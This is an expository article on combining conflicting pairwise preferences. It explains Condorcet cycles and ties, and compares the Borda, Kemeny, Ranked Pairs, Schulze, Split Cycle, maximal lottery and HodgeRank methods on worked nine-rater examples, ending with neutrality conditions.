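# Combining conflicting pairwise preferences: cycles, ties and symmetry conditions

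## How can pairwise judgements from many raters conflict?

Preference aggregation means turning the rankings of several individuals into one ranking, or one choice, for the group. It is studied in social choice theory, a field that spans economics, political science, philosophy and mathematics and draws most of its examples from elections and committees. The mathematics is the same whoever does the ranking, so a *rater* can be any source of comparisons, such as a person or a computer model, and the *options* can be candidates, policies or pieces of text.

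A *ranking* puts the options in order from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines it by three properties: for any two options, one is above the other; no option is above itself; and the order is transitive, meaning that a rater who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The usual shorthand for A first, B second and C last is ABC. Three options can be ranked in six ways. A *profile* is the full list of the raters' rankings.

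From a profile anyone can count, for each two options, how many raters prefer the one and how many the other. The *margin* of A over B is the difference:

$$m(A,B) = \#\{\text{raters who put } A \text{ above } B\} - \#\{\text{raters who put } B \text{ above } A\}$$

It follows that $m(B,A) = -m(A,B)$. When $m(A,B)$ is positive, there is a *majority preference* for A over B, or A beats B. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*.

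### Opposed rankings and circular ones

Two raters with the rankings ABC and CBA disagree about everything. A ranking together with its exact reverse is a *reversal pair*. Every judgement by one rater meets its opposite from the other, so all three margins are zero and there is no Condorcet winner. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a looser definition, under which an option that only ties with its rivals also qualifies. On that definition the reversal pair has three Condorcet winners at once, which is a fair reason to prefer the strict one.)

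The other basic conflict involves three raters, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Moving the top option of each ranking to the bottom gives the next. This is the *Condorcet triplet*, and the same operation on a ranking of n options produces a Condorcet n-tuple. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference runs in a circle, called a *cycle*. These pairwise counts differ from the reversal pair's, although the triplet looks just as balanced because each option comes first once, second once and last once.

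| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pair (ABC, CBA) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condorcet triplet (ABC, BCA, CAB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three raters has a transitive ranking. The cycle appears only in the group's majority preferences, because a different two raters make up each majority. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow illustrated such a cycle with three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. He also thought that then-recent votes in Congress on education were a pure case of this. The options were no federal aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

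Two conditions formalize the idea that both patterns cancel out and should not affect the result. The *neutral reversal requirement* is that adding or removing a reversal pair leaves the result unchanged, and the *neutral Condorcet requirement* is the same condition for a Condorcet n-tuple. Any method that uses only margins already ignores reversal pairs, because they add zero to every margin. Ignoring triplets is a substantive further assumption, because each triplet shifts three margins by one.

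### Two profiles with nine raters

Most profiles are mixtures. The two below have nine raters each, and between them they contain most of the difficulties that matter later.

| Ranking | Raters in Profile One | Raters in Profile Two |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 4 |
| BAC | 2 | 0 |
| BCA | 2 | 3 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 |

The margins, with the raters on each side in brackets, are these:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
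|---|---|---|---|
| Profile One | 1 (5 to 4) | 5 (7 to 2) | −1 (4 to 5) |
| Profile Two | 3 (6 to 3) | 5 (7 to 2) | 1 (5 to 4) |

In Profile One, A beats B and C by a margin of one each, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by a large margin.

Profile Two has a cycle in which A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by only 1. The margins are unequal, unlike those in the pure triplet's cycle. If one of the three BCA raters switched to BAC, A would beat C by 5 to 4 and become the Condorcet winner.

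Neither profile can have a zero margin. All nine raters rank every option, so the two sides of each comparison add up to nine, an odd number, and cannot be equal. The problem with Profile Two is therefore not caused by evenly divided raters.

### Four things that people call a tie

The word "tie" covers at least four situations, and an argument about one of them can be quite wrong about another.

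The simplest conflict is an equal split, in which as many raters prefer A to B as prefer B to A, and the margin is zero. The tie concerns only this pair, so A and B can both still beat C easily.

In a cycle, by contrast, every comparison can have a clear winner. People call it a tie because no option beats all the others. But declaring Profile Two a three-way tie ignores that B beats C by five while C beats A by only one, and that difference may matter.

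A method for combining judgements can also produce ties between whole rankings. The *Kemeny rule* chooses the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual pairwise judgements. The triplet contains nine such judgements, three from each rater. ABC, BCA and CAB tie for best because each agrees with five of them, while the other three rankings each agree with four. This tie does not mean that A, B and C are equally good options. If they were, ACB would be as acceptable as ABC, but by this method it is worse. With the reversal pair, all six rankings tie, since each agrees with exactly three of the six judgements. The Kemeny rule therefore also treats the two patterns differently, although they looked equally balanced. Arrow deals with a simpler case, in which a chooser is indifferent between several best options, by treating the whole set of them as the choice.

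Missing data can look like evenly divided opinion. If no rater has compared A with B, the margin is zero, just as it would be if 500 raters had preferred each option. The mathematician Saharon Shelah remarks, in a paper on majority decisions over pairs, that if no voter has an opinion on any pair, the majority result is always a draw. Even a single abstention may mean indifference or only that the person did not vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voting methods points out. Collecting more comparisons is the obvious way to fill in missing data, but it may not resolve a real division of opinion.

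### Symmetry between raters and between options

Two conditions come up in nearly every argument about ties. Let $F$ be a rule that takes a profile $(R_1, \dots, R_n)$, where $R_i$ is rater $i$'s ranking, and returns a collective result.

*Anonymity* means that the result does not depend on which rater gave which ranking. For every way $\pi$ of shuffling the raters,

$$F(R_{\pi(1)}, \dots, R_{\pi(n)}) = F(R_1, \dots, R_n).$$

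*Neutrality* means that relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way. For every way $\sigma$ of exchanging the names of the options,

$$F(\sigma R_1, \dots, \sigma R_n) = \sigma F(R_1, \dots, R_n).$$

Under neutrality, if every rater swaps A and B, then A and B swap places in the result. A dictatorship, in which one rater's ranking is always the outcome, breaks anonymity. A presumption of innocence is a deliberate breach of neutrality, because "not guilty" wins unless the case for "guilty" is strong enough.

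People can impose anonymity without noticing if they store only the number of raters who gave each ranking, as in "3 ABC, 2 BAC". This format doesn't record who gave which ranking, so nobody can later give an expert's ranking more weight than a novice's.

For two options, May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if the result is a tie or a win for A, and some raters then move towards A while nobody else changes, A wins outright. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of lecture slides on May's paper, gives examples of what each condition excludes. Counting one rater twice violates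 anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the two options violates neutrality, and requiring unanimity violates positive responsiveness, since one changed vote will usually not break a tie. Positive responsiveness is sometimes thought too strong, as *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (2023) notes, whereas anonymity and neutrality are usually accepted as natural.

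May believed his result applied to more than two options, because a group's choice among many can be built from its choices between pairs. Arrow objected, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise results are transitive. Pairwise results that form a cycle are not transitive. If the group would choose A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}, those choices do not determine what it should choose from all three.

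Arrow's theorem covers three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice sets out the now-standard version, which has five conditions. The rule must accept every possible profile of rankings, and it must return a complete and transitive collective ranking. If all raters prefer A to B, the group must too (the weak Pareto principle). The collective order of A and B must depend only on how the raters order A and B, not on where they put C (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single rater's preferences may always prevail (non-dictatorship). Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. His 1950 paper derived the unanimity condition from the assumptions that an option never suffers by rising in the raters' rankings and that no collective preference is fixed in advance. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except transitivity, because it can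 produce cycles.

With three or more options, every method must give up some desirable condition, and theorists have proposed dozens of methods that differ in which conditions they give up. Several of these methods have axioms that extend May's theorem. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) gives one such set and acknowledges that there are others. The proofs don't settle which set of axioms we should prefer.

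### Borda and Condorcet

The oldest version of that disagreement was between two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) and the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), who published his main work on voting in 1785. Ramon Llull had already proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant of Borda's method.

Both men started from contests between pairs of options. Condorcet looked at which option wins each contest, and thought that an option that wins all its contests should win overall. Borda also took into account the margin of each win. In the *Borda count*, an option scores one point each time a rater places another option below it, so a large win over a weak option can outweigh a narrow loss to a strong one.

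In Profile One, Borda's method puts B first even though A beats B 5 to 4. A scores 5 points against B and 5 against C, for a total of 10. B scores 4 against A and 7 against C, for a total of 11. C scores 6 in total.

Condorcet's own example had 81 voters: 30 ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. Here A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, while the Borda scores are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C. He went on to show that the fault, as he saw it, did not lie in Borda's particular choice of points. A has 31 first places, 39 second places and 11 last places; B has 39, 31 and 11. If a first place is worth $s_1$ points and a second place $s_2$, then A's total minus B's is

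$$(31 s_1 + 39 s_2) - (39 s_1 + 31 s_2) = 8(s_2 - s_1),$$

and the last places cancel. A can outscore B only if second place is worth more than first, which nobody would accept. Profile One has the same structure on a smaller scale: A has three first places and four seconds, B has four firsts and three seconds, and each has two lasts.

How much this counts against Borda depends on what one already thinks. Condorcet took it as an objection to every method that awards points by position. But a supporter of Borda can reply that an option with more first places than A, and no more last places, should not lose to A because of one voter in 81.

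Borda's method also breaks Arrow's independence condition, as Profile One again shows. With C present, B leads A by 11 points to 10. If C is removed from every ranking, A leads B by 5 to 4. Arrow thought it plainly wrong for the choice between two candidates to depend on a third in this way. He asked his readers to imagine a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their lists, and argued that the date of the death should not affect the choice among the survivors. Condorcet's principle does not have this fault in Profile One, but it gives no answer in Profile Two, which has no Condorcet winner.

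The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Mathias Risse and the political scientist Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner, and the mathematician Donald Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett among those who side with Borda. Saari's central argument is that the opinions in a complete triplet cancel. Condorcet's 81 voters and the nine raters of Profile One both include complete triplets, so in his view only the remaining raters should decide between A and B.

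## What do the main methods do with a cycle?

In Profile Two, four raters rank the options ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Each option loses once, so whichever one a method picks, a majority prefers another. The methods differ in which majority they override and whether they override it completely or in part.

All of them can work from the three margins alone. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule are normally defined from the raters' rankings, but Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) note in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* that margins are enough for both.

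### The Borda count

As a formula, the Borda score of option $X$ is:

$$b(X) = \sum_{Y \neq X} \#\{\text{raters who put } X \text{ above } Y\}$$

A beats B by 6 points to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

$$b(A) = 6 + 4 = 10, \qquad b(B) = 3 + 7 = 10, \qquad b(C) = 5 + 2 = 7$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a quicker way to get the same totals. With three options, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. A has four firsts and two seconds, B has three firsts and four seconds, and C has two firsts and three seconds.

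So A and B tie, although twice as many raters prefer A to B as prefer B to A. B gets three fewer points than A when the two are compared, but three more when each is compared with C. If just one rater switched from BCA to BAC, A would lead by 11 to 10.

The Borda scores also don't show whether there was a cycle. Nine raters with the rankings 5 ABC, 1 BCA and 3 CBA produce the same totals of 10, 10 and 7, but their preferences contain no cycle, because A beats both B and C by 5 to 4.

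Borda's method needs only addition, so it takes little computation even with thousands of options. It gives each option a score and ranks the options by score, which may produce ties.

### The Kemeny rule

The Kemeny rule scores whole rankings. The agreement count of a ranking $R$ is:

$$K(R) = \sum_{X \text{ above } Y \text{ in } R} \#\{\text{raters who put } X \text{ above } Y\}$$

Nine raters make three judgements each, so the maximum is 27. The six possible rankings score as follows.

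| Ranking | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 7 | 4 | **17** |
| BCA | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| BAC | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| CAB | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| ACB | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| CBA | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

ABC wins with 17. A ranking that agreed with the majority on all three pairs would score 6 + 7 + 5 = 18, but the cycle makes that impossible. Each ranking scores 18 minus the margins of the majorities it disagrees with. ABC disagrees only with the majority for C over A, which has a margin of 1. BCA scores 3 points below 18 because it disagrees with the majority for A over B, and CAB scores 5 below because it disagrees with the majority for B over C. The other three rankings each disagree with two majorities.

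The Kemeny method thus removes all cycles by reversing majorities with the smallest possible total margin. It returns one ranking, or several if they tie for best, so Lederer (2024) defines it in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* as a function from profiles to non-empty sets of strict rankings.

If the top or bottom option in a Kemeny ranking drops out, the remaining options are guaranteed to keep their order, but this guarantee doesn't cover options in the middle. In Profile Two, B is in the middle. If B drops out, only the 5-to-4 majority for C over A remains, and the order of A and C flips. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists consistency when options drop out as an advantage of the rule, a claim that needs this qualification.

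The rule's practical drawback is its computing time. Three options have six rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion. There are faster methods than checking every ranking, but Zwicker (2016), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with a 1989 proof that finding the best ranking is *NP-hard*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is NP-hard even with only four raters.

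Jiang and colleagues cite a 2000 theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far the Borda and Kemeny rankings must agree. The option that Kemeny ranks first always has a higher Borda score than the option that Kemeny ranks last, and the Borda winner is always above the Borda loser in the Kemeny ranking. Beyond that, the two rankings can differ in any way. In Profile Two, the theorem guarantees that A has a higher Borda score than C (10 to 7), but it guarantees nothing about B.

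### Discounting the weakest link

Three further methods are based on the idea that a cycle should be broken at its smallest majority. In Profile Two, the smallest majority is for C over A, and all three methods choose A.

*Ranked Pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

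1. B over C, with a margin of 5, is accepted.
2. A over B, with a margin of 3, is accepted.
3. C over A, with a margin of 1, would complete a cycle, so it is skipped.

The accepted preferences give the ranking ABC.

The *Schulze method*, also called Beat Path, compares chains of majority preferences. A path from X to Y is a sequence of options that starts at X and ends at Y, in which each option beats the next. Its strength is the smallest margin along it. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. In Profile Two the strongest paths are these:

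| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 3 | 3 (through B) |
| from B | 1 (through C) | – | 5 |
| from C | 1 | 1 (through A) | – |

The path from A to B has strength 3 and the path from B to A has strength 1, so A ranks above B. A also ranks above C by 3 to 1, and B ranks above C by 5 to 1, so the ranking is again ABC.

A newer method, Split Cycle (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021), discards every majority preference that has the smallest margin in some cycle. The remaining preferences count as defeats, and the undefeated options win. Profile Two has one cycle, and its smallest margin is 1, for C over A. With that preference discarded, A defeats B and B defeats C, so only A is undefeated. A cycle raises the margin that one option needs to defeat another, but only until the cycle disappears. Holliday and Pacuit compare this to sports in which a player must win by two.

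The methods pick the same winner but treat the majority for C over A differently. Ranked Pairs and Schulze reverse it, because both put A above C. Split Cycle only withdraws it, so that neither A nor C defeats the other. This difference doesn't affect who wins here, but it can with more options. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with six options in which A beats F, F beats E and E beats D, each by 4. Under Schulze's method, this chain is enough for A to eliminate D, even though no majority prefers A to D. Holliday and Pacuit think this would be hard to explain to D's supporters. Split Cycle leaves D among the winners.

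The simpler *minimax* method ignores paths and chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest. It also picks A in Profile Two, where A's worst loss is 1, B's is 3 and C's is 5. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) cites simulations in which the Schulze method agreed with minimax almost 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, minimax can choose an option that loses to every other. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 3, and that each of them beats D by 1. Minimax chooses D because its worst loss is 1, while A, B and C each have a loss of 3. Split Cycle keeps A, B and C as joint winners, since D is not in the cycle and the cycle therefore gives no reason to doubt D's defeats.

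All three weakest-link methods have the same weakness as the Kemeny rule when B drops out. C beats A by 5 to 4 without B, but adding B makes A the winner, even though B doesn't win and nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Holliday and Pacuit accept this. They discuss a similar cycle of three and argue that when every option loses to something, the fairest choice is the one with the smallest loss, even if it would lose a two-option contest.

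They do want A to still win when B joins if A would win without B and a majority prefers A to B. They call this condition *stability for winners*. The change from C to A in Profile Two does not violate it, because a majority prefers the newcomer B to C. Split Cycle always satisfies the condition, but Ranked Pairs and Schulze can violate it.

Split Cycle leaves more ties than Schulze's method or Ranked Pairs. Every winner under either of those methods is also a Split Cycle winner, but not the other way round. Holliday and Pacuit used simulations to see whether the extra decisiveness was worth having. With seven options and between 9 and 1,001 raters, Schulze's method violated stability for winners in over half of the profiles where it had fewer winners than Split Cycle. For Ranked Pairs, the corresponding share was around 85%, in tests with six or seven options and 55 or 101 raters whose rankings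 were drawn at random. These violations count against the two methods only if one accepts the criterion, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed themselves. Somebody who has to name a single winner may prefer an occasional violation to a coin toss between the undefeated options.

Schulze's method and Split Cycle are quick to compute. The time for Schulze's algorithm grows with the cube of the number of options, and a modified version of it finds the Split Cycle winners. Ranked Pairs is also quick if all margins differ. If some are equal, the result can depend on the order in which the method considers them, and finding every option that could win under some order becomes hard. Because of this, Holliday and Pacuit could test Ranked Pairs on only four combinations of options and raters.

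Schulze's method is the only one of the three that is widely used. By Schulze's own count, more than 200 organisations have adopted it, including the software project Debian, and the Wikimedia Foundation has used it to elect its board.

### Maximal lotteries

A different response to a cycle is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the margins. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected margin. If $p$ gives option $X$ the probability $p_X$, its expected margin over option $Y$ is

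$$m(p, Y) = \sum_X p_X \, m(X, Y).$$

The lottery is maximal if this expected margin is at least zero for every option $Y$. Checking single options is enough, because the expected margin over a rival lottery is an average of the expected margins over its options.

For Profile Two the maximal lottery is A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. Its expected margins are

$$\text{over A:} \quad \tfrac{1}{9}(-3) + \tfrac{3}{9}(1) = 0$$

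$$\text{over B:} \quad \tfrac{5}{9}(3) + \tfrac{3}{9}(-5) = 0$$

$$\text{over C:} \quad \tfrac{5}{9}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{9}(5) = 0$$

No option beats it. A on its own would not pass this test, because C beats A by 1.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets 5 parts because B beats C by 5, C gets 3 because A beats B by 3, and B gets 1 because C beats A by 1. C is three times as likely to win as B, even though Borda and Kemeny both rank C last, because C is the only option that beats A, the most likely winner.

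Oddly, this can lower an option's probability when its support grows. Suppose two more raters join, one ranking the options ABC and the other BCA. They cancel out on every pair except B and C, where both prefer B, so the margin of B over C rises from 5 to 7. B's probability then falls from 1/9 to 1/11, while A's rises from 5/9 to 7/11. The extra support for B over C helps A because it weakens C, the only option that beats A.

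The probabilities can also jump when a single rater changes their ranking. If one of the original BCA raters switches to BAC, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises from 5/9 to 1. Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all choose A both before and after the switch.

In exchange, the lottery does not have to discard any of the three majorities, and all three margins affect the result. Standard linear programming also finds the lottery quickly, because the problem is the same as finding an optimal strategy in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

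### Splitting the margins into scores and a cycle

The methods so far give different answers, but they don't say how serious the cycle is. One way to measure this is to ask how well a single score for each option could explain the margins. If option $X$ has the score $s_X$, the scores predict that X beats Y by $s_X - s_Y$. The best scores are those that make the squared errors as small as possible:

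$$\min_{s} \sum_{\{X,Y\}} \big( m(X,Y) - (s_X - s_Y) \big)^2$$

Only differences between scores matter, so we can require them to add up to zero. When every rater has ranked all $n$ options, the solution is to add up each option's margins and divide by $n$:

$$s_A = \frac{3 - 1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad s_B = \frac{-3 + 5}{3} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad s_C = \frac{1 - 5}{3} = -\frac{4}{3}$$

Subtracting the predicted margins from the actual ones leaves the same amount on every edge of the cycle.

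| | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B over C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The scores put A and B level and C below them, as Borda did. This is no coincidence. If there are $N$ raters, then $(N + m(X,Y))/2$ of them put X above Y. Adding this up over all of X's rivals gives

$$b(X) = \frac{(n-1)N}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{Y \neq X} m(X,Y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_X = \frac{2}{n}\left( b(X) - \frac{(n-1)N}{2} \right).$$

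For Profile Two, the least-squares score is $s_X = \tfrac{2}{3}(b(X) - 9)$, which turns the Borda scores 10, 10 and 7 into 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The least-squares scores are Borda scores on a different scale, so the Borda count discards exactly the cyclic part. This is also why, of the methods here, only Borda and its least-squares version ignore Condorcet triplets.

To remove the cycle, Kemeny reverses only the majority with a margin of 1. Borda subtracts 3 from every edge, including the two larger majorities, which eliminates A's entire lead over B.

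The split comes from the analysis of electrical circuits, and Peyton Young applied it to Borda's method in 1974. Zwicker used it to explain how cycles arise in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (1991). He calls the sum of the margins around the triangle the *spin*, and each edge of the cyclic part gets a third of it. In Profile Two, the spin is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so each edge gets 3.

He observes that even a single transitive ranking has a cyclic part. One rater with the ranking ABC contributes margins of 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. The ranking therefore has a cyclic part of 1/3 on each edge, but its score part is large enough to hide it. Three of the six possible rankings have cyclic parts in one direction and three in the other. All nine raters in Profile Two have cyclic parts in the same direction, which add up to 3 on each edge, the most that nine raters can produce. Their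 score parts largely cancel, so the cycle becomes visible.

Profile One has no majority cycle, but its margins still have a cyclic part. The margins are 1 for A over B, 5 for B over C and −1 for C over A, so the spin is 5 and the cyclic part is 5/3 on each edge. The score part for A over B is $1 - 5/3 = -2/3$. B is therefore ahead on scores alone, and A has a 5-to-4 majority over B only because the cyclic part outweighs the score part. This fully explains why Borda picks B and Condorcet picks A. Which of them is right depends on whether the cyclic part should count.

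When this least-squares method is applied to incomplete data, it is called *HodgeRank*. Jiang and colleagues had in mind data such as Netflix film ratings, where 99% of the possible ratings were missing. The ordinary Borda count does badly with such data because it would give more points to an option that won 40 of its 100 comparisons than to one that won 9 of 10. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) likewise presents least squares as an extension of Borda to incomplete and unbalanced comparisons. HodgeRank replaces each margin by its average over the raters who compared the pair, and weights the squared error by the number of those raters. A pair that nobody has compared gets no weight, so the method does not treat missing data as an even split. For Profile Two, averaging only divides everything by nine, so the scores become 2/27,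 2/27 and −4/27, and the cyclic part becomes 1/3 on each edge.

When some pairs haven't been compared, the cyclic part can have two components. One consists of cycles among three options that raters have compared with each other. The other consists of cycles that appear only in longer loops, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A when nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Jiang and colleagues separate the two because they affect the ranking differently. If the inconsistencies are mostly in small triangles of similar options, the coarse ranking may still be reliable. For example, food lovers' preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

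The size of the cyclic part also indicates how far to trust the scores. In Profile Two the squared margins add up to 9 + 25 + 1 = 35, of which the score part accounts for 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 and the cyclic part for 27. The scores therefore explain only 23% of the total, compared with 69% in Profile One. Jiang and colleagues argue that when the cyclic part is as important as it is in Profile Two, there is no reason to think the scores more informative than the cycle. By that standard, the Borda tie between A and B should not carry much weight. Computing these values requires only solving a system of linear equations.

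The split also helps explain why the Kemeny rule is so hard to compute. Zwicker's 2016 paper shows that if the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny gives the same result as Borda and is easy to compute. This always happens when raters only sort the options into two groups, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The margin between two options is then the difference in how many raters accept them, so the acceptance counts account for every margin and there is no cyclic part. But if members of a hiring committee each sort applicants into three groups, such as strong, possible and unsuitable, finding the three-group sorting that best agrees with theirs is already NP-hard.

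### The results side by side

Five of the seven methods, counting the lottery, favour A alone in Profile Two, and the other two rank A and B equally.

| Method | Result for Profile Two | What it returns | What happens to the cycle | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A 10, B 10, C 7 | Scores, and so a ranking with possible ties | Drops the cyclic part, 3 on each edge | Very low |
| Kemeny | ABC, with 17 of 27 agreements | One or more rankings | Reverses C over A | NP-hard |
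| Ranked Pairs | A wins; ABC | A ranking | Reverses C over A | Low, unless margins are equal |
| Schulze | A wins; ABC | A ranking and a set of winners | Reverses C over A | Low (cubic) |
| Split Cycle | A wins | A set of undefeated options | Withdraws C over A | Low (cubic) |
| Maximal lottery | A 5/9, B 1/9, C 3/9 | A probability for each option | Keeps all three margins | Low (linear program) |
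| HodgeRank | A 2/27, B 2/27, C −4/27; cyclic part 1/3 on each edge | Scores and a measure of inconsistency | Leaves it out of the scores but reports its size | Low (linear equations) |

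## What do the two neutrality requirements say, and what follows from them?

Donald Saari's 2003 article *Capturing the "Will of the People"* introduces a method that identifies which combinations of rankings are ties, removes them, and decides by the rankings that remain. Saari illustrates it with an election in which forty-five voters support Sally and forty support Bill. Each of Bill's supporters is paired with one of Sally's, and each pair is a tie. Removing the forty pairs leaves five voters who support Sally, so she wins. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, sets out Saari's argument in detail before rejecting it.

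For more than two options, Saari proposes removing reversal pairs and Condorcet n-tuples. Write $P + Q$ for the profile that contains all the raters of $P$ and all those of $Q$. Let $\bar R$ be the reverse of the ranking $R$, and let $R_k$ be the ranking that results from moving the top option of $R$ to the bottom $k$ times. For every profile $P$ and every ranking $R$, the neutral reversal requirement (NRR) and the neutral Condorcet requirement (NCR) are

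$$\text{NRR:} \quad F(P + \{R, \bar R\}) = F(P)$$

$$\text{NCR:} \quad F(P + \{R_0, R_1, \dots, R_{n-1}\}) = F(P).$$

Each condition compares profiles with different numbers of raters, so it applies only to rules that accept any number of them.

With two options, NRR and NCR are the same condition, because moving the top option of AB to the bottom gives BA, which is also the reverse of AB. The story of Sally and Bill therefore supports both conditions equally, and doesn't help us choose between them when a third option makes them differ.

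### The two halves of NRR

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, state NRR in terms of defeats between options. If $P'$ is $P$ with a reversal pair added, then X defeats Y in $P$ if and only if X defeats Y in $P'$. The upward half is that adding the pair never removes a defeat, and the downward half is that it never creates one.

Plurality voting, which ranks options by their number of first places, fails both halves. Adding the ballots ABC and CBA gives A and C one more first place each and B none. If B was one first place ahead of A, B no longer defeats A. If A and B were tied, A now defeats B.

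The Pareto rule, under which X defeats Y only if every rater prefers X to Y, fails only the upward half. A reversal pair always includes a rater who does not prefer X to Y, so adding one removes every defeat and cannot create any.

Holliday and Pacuit use upward NRR to characterize majority rule for two options without May's positive responsiveness, which they think is too strong. Their conditions are anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity (a defeat survives if a rater moves the winner up), respect for unanimous preferences, and upward NRR. Part of the proof follows the story of Sally and Bill. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y. Removing pairs of raters with opposite preferences eventually leaves only supporters of X, who are unanimous, so X defeats Y. Upward NRR preserves that defeat when the pairs are added back.

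Risse notes that someone might object to NRR by refusing to discard ABC and CBA, because together these rankings suggest that A and C are each rather bad for somebody, which favors B as a compromise. He doesn't pursue this objection because Borda and Kemeny both satisfy NRR, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The same two rankings also support the opposite conclusion, because one rater ranks A first, the other ranks C first, and neither ranks B first.

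### Reversal symmetry is a different condition

NRR is easy to confuse with *reversal symmetry*, which requires the collective ranking to reverse if every rater's ranking is reversed. NRR concerns the addition of two raters rather than a change to the whole profile, and neither condition implies the other.

Minimax satisfies NRR because it uses only margins. But it lacks reversal symmetry, under which an option that wins alone cannot win alone again when every ranking is reversed. In the earlier example with four options, minimax chooses D even though A, B and C each beat D by 1. When every ranking is reversed, D beats each of the others by 1, so it has no losses and wins alone again.

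Conversely, the Pareto rule fails NRR but has reversal symmetry, because reversing every ranking reverses every unanimous preference.

### Balanced sets

Risse proposes a third condition, the *neutral balance requirement* (NBR), under which adding or removing a balanced set of rankings leaves the result unchanged. A set is *balanced* if its pairwise judgements can be matched one-to-one with opposite judgements in the set or, equivalently, if all its margins are zero.

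Every reversal pair is balanced, so any rule that satisfies NBR satisfies NRR. With three options the converse also holds, because every balanced set can be divided into reversal pairs. With four options it can't always. Risse's example has six rankings:

ABCD, CBAD, ADCB, DBCA, BDAC, CDAB

No ranking here is the reverse of another, yet three raters take each side of every comparison.

For an anonymous rule, NBR says precisely that only margins matter. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ have the same margins, and let $\bar Q$ be $Q$ with every ranking reversed. Then $Q + \bar Q$ is balanced, and so is $P + \bar Q$. Adding $Q + \bar Q$ to $P$ gives the same profile as adding $P + \bar Q$ to $Q$, so by NBR

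$$F(P) = F(P + Q + \bar Q) = F(Q).$$

In the other direction, a rule that uses only margins obviously ignores anything that adds zero to all of them.

### Which methods satisfy which requirement?

Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, minimax and maximal lotteries all work from margins, so they satisfy NRR and NBR. They all fail NCR. Any method that always elects the Condorcet winner fails it, as Profile One will show.

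A different family of rules, the *positional scoring rules*, satisfies NCR. Such a rule gives an option $w_1$ points for each first place, $w_2$ for each second place, and so on down to $w_n$ for each last place. A Condorcet n-tuple puts every option in every position once, so it adds $w_1 + \dots + w_n$ points to each option's total and leaves the differences between totals unchanged.

Only some of them satisfy NRR. An option in position $k$ of one ranking is in position $n + 1 - k$ of its reverse, so a reversal pair has no effect only if

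$$w_k + w_{n+1-k} \text{ is the same for every } k.$$

With three options, this means $w_1 + w_3 = 2w_2$, so the weight for second place must be the average of the weights for first and last, as in the Borda count.

| Method | NRR | NBR | NCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, minimax, maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plurality | No | No | Yes |
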